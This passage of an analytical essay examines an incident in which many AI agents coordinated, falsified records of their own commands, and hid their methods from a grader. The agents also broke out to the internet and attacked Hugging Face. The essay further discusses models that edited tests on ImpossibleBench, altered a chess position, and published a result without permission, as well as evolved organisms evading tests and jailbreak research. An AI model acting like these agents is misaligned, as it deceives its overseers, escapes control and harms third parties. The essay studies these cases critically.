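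This describes ordinary coding agents well, but it was wrong about the incident, as his readers pointed out. On 1 September, Newport added a correction saying that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops, which did little or no delegating of this kind. He also wrote that training the model to cooperate might have made the loops' communication "somewhat expected".

His readers disagreed about that. One called the agents' hierarchy emergent, meaning nobody had designed it. Another replied that OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate, so its collaboration was no surprise. The first answered that splitting up one job is different from hundreds of agents with separate tasks organising themselves without a manager. OpenAI had taught its models to work together through an official tool, and believes the habit spread to settings without one. Training can thus explain why the agents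 tended to cooperate, but they still had to work out how. For example, they developed personal mailboxes, and a way of signing messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another.

Newport also warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and may borrow from science fiction about AI. This is a fair warning about the more dramatic quotations, but the agents' actions support the main story. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flags, and in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, they ran small tests in which they falsified the record of their own commands. Neither makes much sense unless the agents believed that a grader would check their methods.

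Newport's last claim was that a long chain of prompts almost certainly ends in "a garbled version of your intended goal". A reader objected that the agents had pursued clear technical goals intelligently and persistently. Both are partly right, because most agents kept trying to pass the test but dropped the condition that they do it honestly, and some stopped working on their own tasks altogether.

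### Which parts are evidence of general capability

The steps of the break-in vary a great deal in how much ability they required.

| Step | What it required | Evidence of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving notes on the package server | Access that the agents already had | Weak |
| Calculating the flags | Public code and some reasoning | Modest |
| Finding Hugging Face credentials | A search of public data | Weak |
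| Getting from the server to the internet | A previously unknown flaw | Strong |
| Running commands at Hugging Face | Several unknown flaws, used together | Strong |
| Joining the attack later | Instructions and tools from other agents | Weak |

The number of agents weakens even the strong evidence somewhat. If each of 700 agents had an independent one in a thousand chance of finding a particular flaw, there would be a 50% chance that at least one of them found it. The message board then let hundreds of other agents use what one had found. For example, a Sol agent ran commands at Hugging Face by reproducing an attack that the research model had already developed. The discovery is good evidence that the research model can occasionally find such a flaw, but much weaker evidence that it would in a typical run.

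Schneier went further, arguing that "lots of models could have done the same thing" with better supporting software. He cited the security company Aisle, which had reproduced some of Claude Mythos's discoveries with a smaller model. Reproducing a known discovery can be much easier than making it, and most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested on ExploitGym solved very few tasks even with standard defences turned off. But neither Schneier's claim nor Ptacek's similar one has been tested.

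Finding flaws is also a specialised skill, and the research model had practised related behaviour in training. The agents' other work is better evidence of general capability, because it took abilities that would help in almost any kind of research. The agents inferred how an unseen grader might work, designed experiments to find out, wrote handover notes that a successor could use, and dropped a hypothesis when the data contradicted it. But METR cautions that it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and that Sol may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

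Ordinary benchmark scores for the research model would be more informative than any of this, but OpenAI's reports on the incident don't include them. A rerun in which the agents couldn't communicate would show how far one could get alone. One of Newport's readers suggested that the agents did much of what they did only because they believed in a stricter check. A rerun in which they were told that the grader checks only the flag would test this. OpenAI has deactivated the research model and says that even its own researchers can't use it, so for now anyone trying these experiments would need a different model.

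## Whether breaking a rule is creative

Psychologists usually define creativity as producing ideas that are both novel and useful. In humans, it is only weakly connected to intelligence, though many people treat it as a sign of intelligence and may assume that a creative escape must come from an intelligent model. *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty* (Reis, Pfister and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which intelligence correlated at 0.25 with divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. Intelligence would then account for only about 6% of the differences between people in this ability. The correlation with creative achievements was lower, at 0.16.

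Many circumventions fail one of the two conditions for creativity. The models that edited the tests in ImpossibleBench got the result they were after, but almost any programmer would have thought of the trick. The agents that broke into Hugging Face combined unknown flaws in a new way, but the attack did not raise their scores. A generous judge could still call the individual attacks creative, since each one worked, even though the plan as a whole failed. The OpenAI model that published its contest result without permission has a much better claim to creativity for disproving the unit distance conjecture, which required no rule-breaking.

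Novelty can also mean that a trick is new to the model that uses it, or that it is new to everyone. A model that repeats an attack from its training data has produced nothing new in either sense, though people who have never seen the attack may still be impressed.

### Rules and assumptions

People often praise creative thinkers for breaking rules when they have only dropped an assumption nobody required them to make. In a well-known puzzle, the solver must connect nine dots arranged in a square by drawing four straight lines without lifting the pen. Most people keep their lines inside the square and fail. The solution extends outside the square, which the rules allow. Drawing a fifth line would also connect the dots, but it would not solve the puzzle, because the four-line limit is part of the puzzle.

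One rough test of whether breaking a rule is creative is whether the person who set the task would accept the result after seeing how it was produced. The puzzle's author would accept lines outside the square. METR does not accept answers that a model copied from hidden source code. In the chess experiment, the model broke a rule that defines chess by changing the stored position, so few people would count the result as a win.

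Some cases are hard to judge. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin in which students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One program made a move extremely far away. Its opponents tried to store a board big enough to include that move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The move was legal, and it broke only the other students' assumption that nobody would play there. But if the contest was meant to find the program that played best, the crashes didn't show which one that was.

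### Loopholes found without understanding

Digital evolution produced that opening move without anyone designing it. In digital evolution, a program makes many copies of a candidate solution, changes them at random, scores the results, and copies the highest scorers again. Lehman and colleagues use the same definition of creativity as Reis and colleagues, in slightly different words, and argue that evolution can meet it despite having no foresight or intentions.

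Their collection contains 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions. It can't show how often evolution exploits a gap between the score and what the researchers wanted, but it has many examples. In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault. A program meant to repair a faulty sorting program made it return an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, a candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring function then gave full marks to every candidate.

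All of these results were unexpected and scored well. Their usefulness depends on whether we judge them by the score or by the purpose of the score. An evolved lens system performed twice as well as the best earlier designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The specification did not rule that out, so the design violated an assumption without breaking a rule, but it was still useless to anyone who wanted to build a lens.

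A solution that exploits a flaw can also be useful for something other than its intended task. Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft gently as they landed on a carrier. The process produced a controller that applied a braking force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero, which earned a perfect score. The controller would have been terrible at landing a real plane, but the experiment helped start a field of research that uses search to test software.

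The most instructive case for language models involves simulated organisms that seemed to hide from a test. Charles Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he measured every mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated any that outpaced its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever they received the test's inputs. When Ofria randomised those inputs, the organisms began sometimes skipping the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test by luck and replicated faster afterwards.

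The organisms did not know they were being tested. Mutants that replicated fast during the test died out, and those that happened to replicate more slowly survived. Selection alone can therefore produce behaviour that looks like deliberate evasion. Training a language model also selects behaviour by its score, so similar behaviour in a model may not be cunning, though it would strike many people that way.

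Unlike these organisms, language models can read the rules. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote that they were not authorised to carry out the attack. That makes the rule-breaking deliberate, but no more novel or useful. Finding a loophole within a few attempts in an unfamiliar environment would be better evidence of understanding.

### Who is creative in a jailbreak

When a person jailbreaks a chatbot, most of the creativity usually belongs to whoever invented the prompt. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, interviewed dozens of people who attack language models. They describe the activity as manual, non-malicious and aimed at finding a model's limits, and say it depends heavily on teamwork and an "alchemist mindset". If they are right about teamwork, the credit for a jailbreak often belongs more to a community than to one person. The interviews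 may understate how much of the activity is malicious, because people with malicious aims are probably less willing to be interviewed.

Keturakis (2026), in *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, reads jailbreaks as a literary form. He compares them to the work of artists who use a machine against its purpose, such as one who went through a supermarket's self-checkout without buying anything and got a receipt showing this. Keturakis studied prompts that a community of users had collected and ranked, and left out the near-gibberish strings that automated search produces. His argument therefore covers only the kind of jailbreak most likely to be creative.

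He also suggests that jailbreaks in story form work best when they borrow popular plots, because models' training data contains so many of them. If so, the story isn't original. Only the first people to use a familiar story to jailbreak a model did something original, and most users of a jailbreak copy it from others.

The target model may still produce something original once it complies. If it writes a good poem under a jailbreak, it deserves credit for the poem but not for the circumvention.

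### Do guardrails suppress creativity?

In June 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" claimed that guardrails normally suppress the creativity seen in images a model makes when someone pushes it away from its usual behavior.

Striking images are weak evidence that breaking a rule is creative. A strange prompt is likely to produce a strange picture whether or not a guardrail is involved, and people share only the best results. A proper test would be to give the same prompts to two versions of a model that differ only in their safety training, then have judges rate the images for originality and quality without knowing which version made them.

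The closest evidence compares the text that models produce before and after post-training. Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after it has learned from its original body of writing. It includes safety training, but also teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and give answers that people like. Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied how one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, affects the diversity of a model's output. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) cites their work as part of a growing literature on the loss of diversity.

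West and Potts compared the base version of Llama 3.1, which has had no post-training, with four post-trained versions. They asked each version for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7. The base model also gave 7 most often, but its answers were spread far more evenly, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing bias.

The models then played two games against a program that had the model's probability for each move. A predictable player loses badly to such an opponent. In a third experiment, human judges compared four-line poems on four topics, with five poems per topic from each model. The table shows the 70-billion-parameter versions that took part in all three experiments. Each game score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

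| Version | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek | Most original poem | Most pleasant poem | Most preferred poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −15.0 | +51.0 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Tulu-Full | −33.6 | −33.6 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests. This is unlikely to be luck, because if the three models were equally original, a particular one would win all four only once in 81 tries. But four short poems are a narrow test of creativity. The judges mostly didn't like the base model's poems, which had the worst typical ranking for preference. Preference had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08) and a modest one with pleasantness (0.34). Developers who train models on people's preferences may therefore be training them to be pleasant at the expense of originality.

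This supports part of roon's claim, since post-training seems to make models more predictable. But the experiment doesn't isolate safety training, and teaching a model to give the answer most people like could narrow its output without any guardrails. A jailbreak also doesn't turn a post-trained model back into a base model. The results also weaken the case for treating unpredictability as a sign of intelligence, because the versions that scored better on standard benchmarks tended to do worse on the number and game tasks.

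### How alike are the answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is the best-known evidence that different models give similar responses. Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and report 25 of the models in detail, with 50 responses from each model to each request. They converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where identical texts score 1. Responses from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

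Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study lacks a suitable comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Nobody measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be.

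They also re-examined the study's most famous example, in which responses to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. In 750 new responses from 15 models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver, with many rarer comparisons besides. To summarise this variety, they calculated an effective number of comparisons:

effective number = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

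Here p is each comparison's share of the total. Four equally common comparisons would give 4, and four unequally common ones would give less. The result was 6.23, but much of that came from responses that offered several metaphors. Among responses that gave only one, the result was 1.86, so the models were very repetitive on this request. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

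Their most useful finding for roon's claim is that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety. Even without a changed prompt, five responses drawn at random from their pool would include at least one with no river about two thirds of the time. A user can therefore get varied responses without getting past any guardrail. However, an embedding measures only how different the responses are, so a varied set of bad metaphors would score well.

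Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the sameness comes from the original training text, post-training, memorisation or something else, so their study can't show that guardrails cause it. The earlier experiments on reasoning scores didn't measure variety.

### Dishonesty and creativity in people

Another version of the argument is that if creative people are more willing to break rules, a model that breaks rules may also be creative. Gino and Ariely (2012) reported five experiments that linked creativity to dishonesty, and suggested that creative people cheat more because they are better at justifying it to themselves. Reis and colleagues note that several later studies using a similar method to put people in a creative frame of mind did not replicate the finding.

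A 2014 paper by Francesca Gino and Scott Wiltermuth, "Evil Genius?", claimed the reverse, that cheating makes people more creative. This claim is the closest to the popular idea that breaking rules frees the imagination, but the paper no longer counts as evidence because *Psychological Science* retracted it in July 2023 at Harvard's request (Fortune, 2023).

In one of its experiments, 178 people had a chance to cheat on a coin toss and then listed uses for a newspaper. The cheaters averaged 8.3 uses and the rest 6.5. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 3)*, found that the data were sorted by number of uses except for 13 of the 43 cheaters, and concluded that someone had altered those 13 values by hand. When they replaced the values with ones that fit the order, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

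A 2012 paper on dishonesty that Gino and Ariely also co-wrote has been retracted over concerns about fabricated data, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. The retraction does not cover their creativity paper.

*Creativity and unethicality* (Storme, Celik and Myszkowski, 2021) pooled 36 studies with 6,783 participants. According to *More creative people tend to also be more unethical* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022), it found a weak positive association between creativity and unethical behaviour. The association appeared only in studies that measured unethical behaviour objectively, not in those that relied on self-reports, possibly because people hide their misdeeds in questionnaires. The analysis came out before the 2023 retraction, so it may include data that researchers would now leave out.

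Newer and larger studies give less support to the link. *Are Creative People More Unethical?* (Zettler, 2021) describes two studies of about 1,000 people each. In one, creative people came up with more and better excuses for behaving unethically, but were equally good at finding reasons to behave well. The other used two cheating tasks. On the more trustworthy one, people who rated themselves as creative cheated slightly more, while people who did well on creativity tests cheated slightly less.

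An experiment by Reis and colleagues separates inclination from ability unusually well. Each of 450 adults thought of a number from 1 to 8, saw a random number on a screen, and earned a bonus by saying that the two matched. Lying took no creativity, and nobody could check which number a participant had thought of. The participants then spent about ten minutes on one of two creative exercises or a rule-following one, and played again.

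An honest group would report a match 12.5% of the time. The published estimates imply that about 27% of participants claimed one before the exercise and 48% after it. If everyone with a real match reported it, then

claimed matches = 12.5% + 87.5% × share who would lie

which puts that share at about 16% before and 41% after. The increase was similar in all three groups, so the creative exercises don't seem to have caused it. The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect, though. The 95% confidence interval allows the odds of claiming a match to have grown twice as much after the creative exercises as after the rule-following one, or only about 0.6 times as much.

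Even a solid finding about people would carry over poorly to language models. One proposed explanation for the link between creativity and rule-breaking is that creative people feel entitled to break rules because they expect their work to be valuable, and there is little reason to expect such entitlement in a model. Training also changes a model's inclination to break rules far more than ten minutes of word puzzles changes a person's, and a stricter instruction can do the same.

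Self-justification is the explanation most likely to apply. Mythos 5's belief that the people it attacked were simulated resembles a person's excuse for cheating. But a bad excuse takes little creativity, and a model good at inventing excuses may be just as good at finding reasons to stop. Researchers could test the link directly by prompting a model for more varied ideas and measuring whether it then cheats more often on ImpossibleBench.
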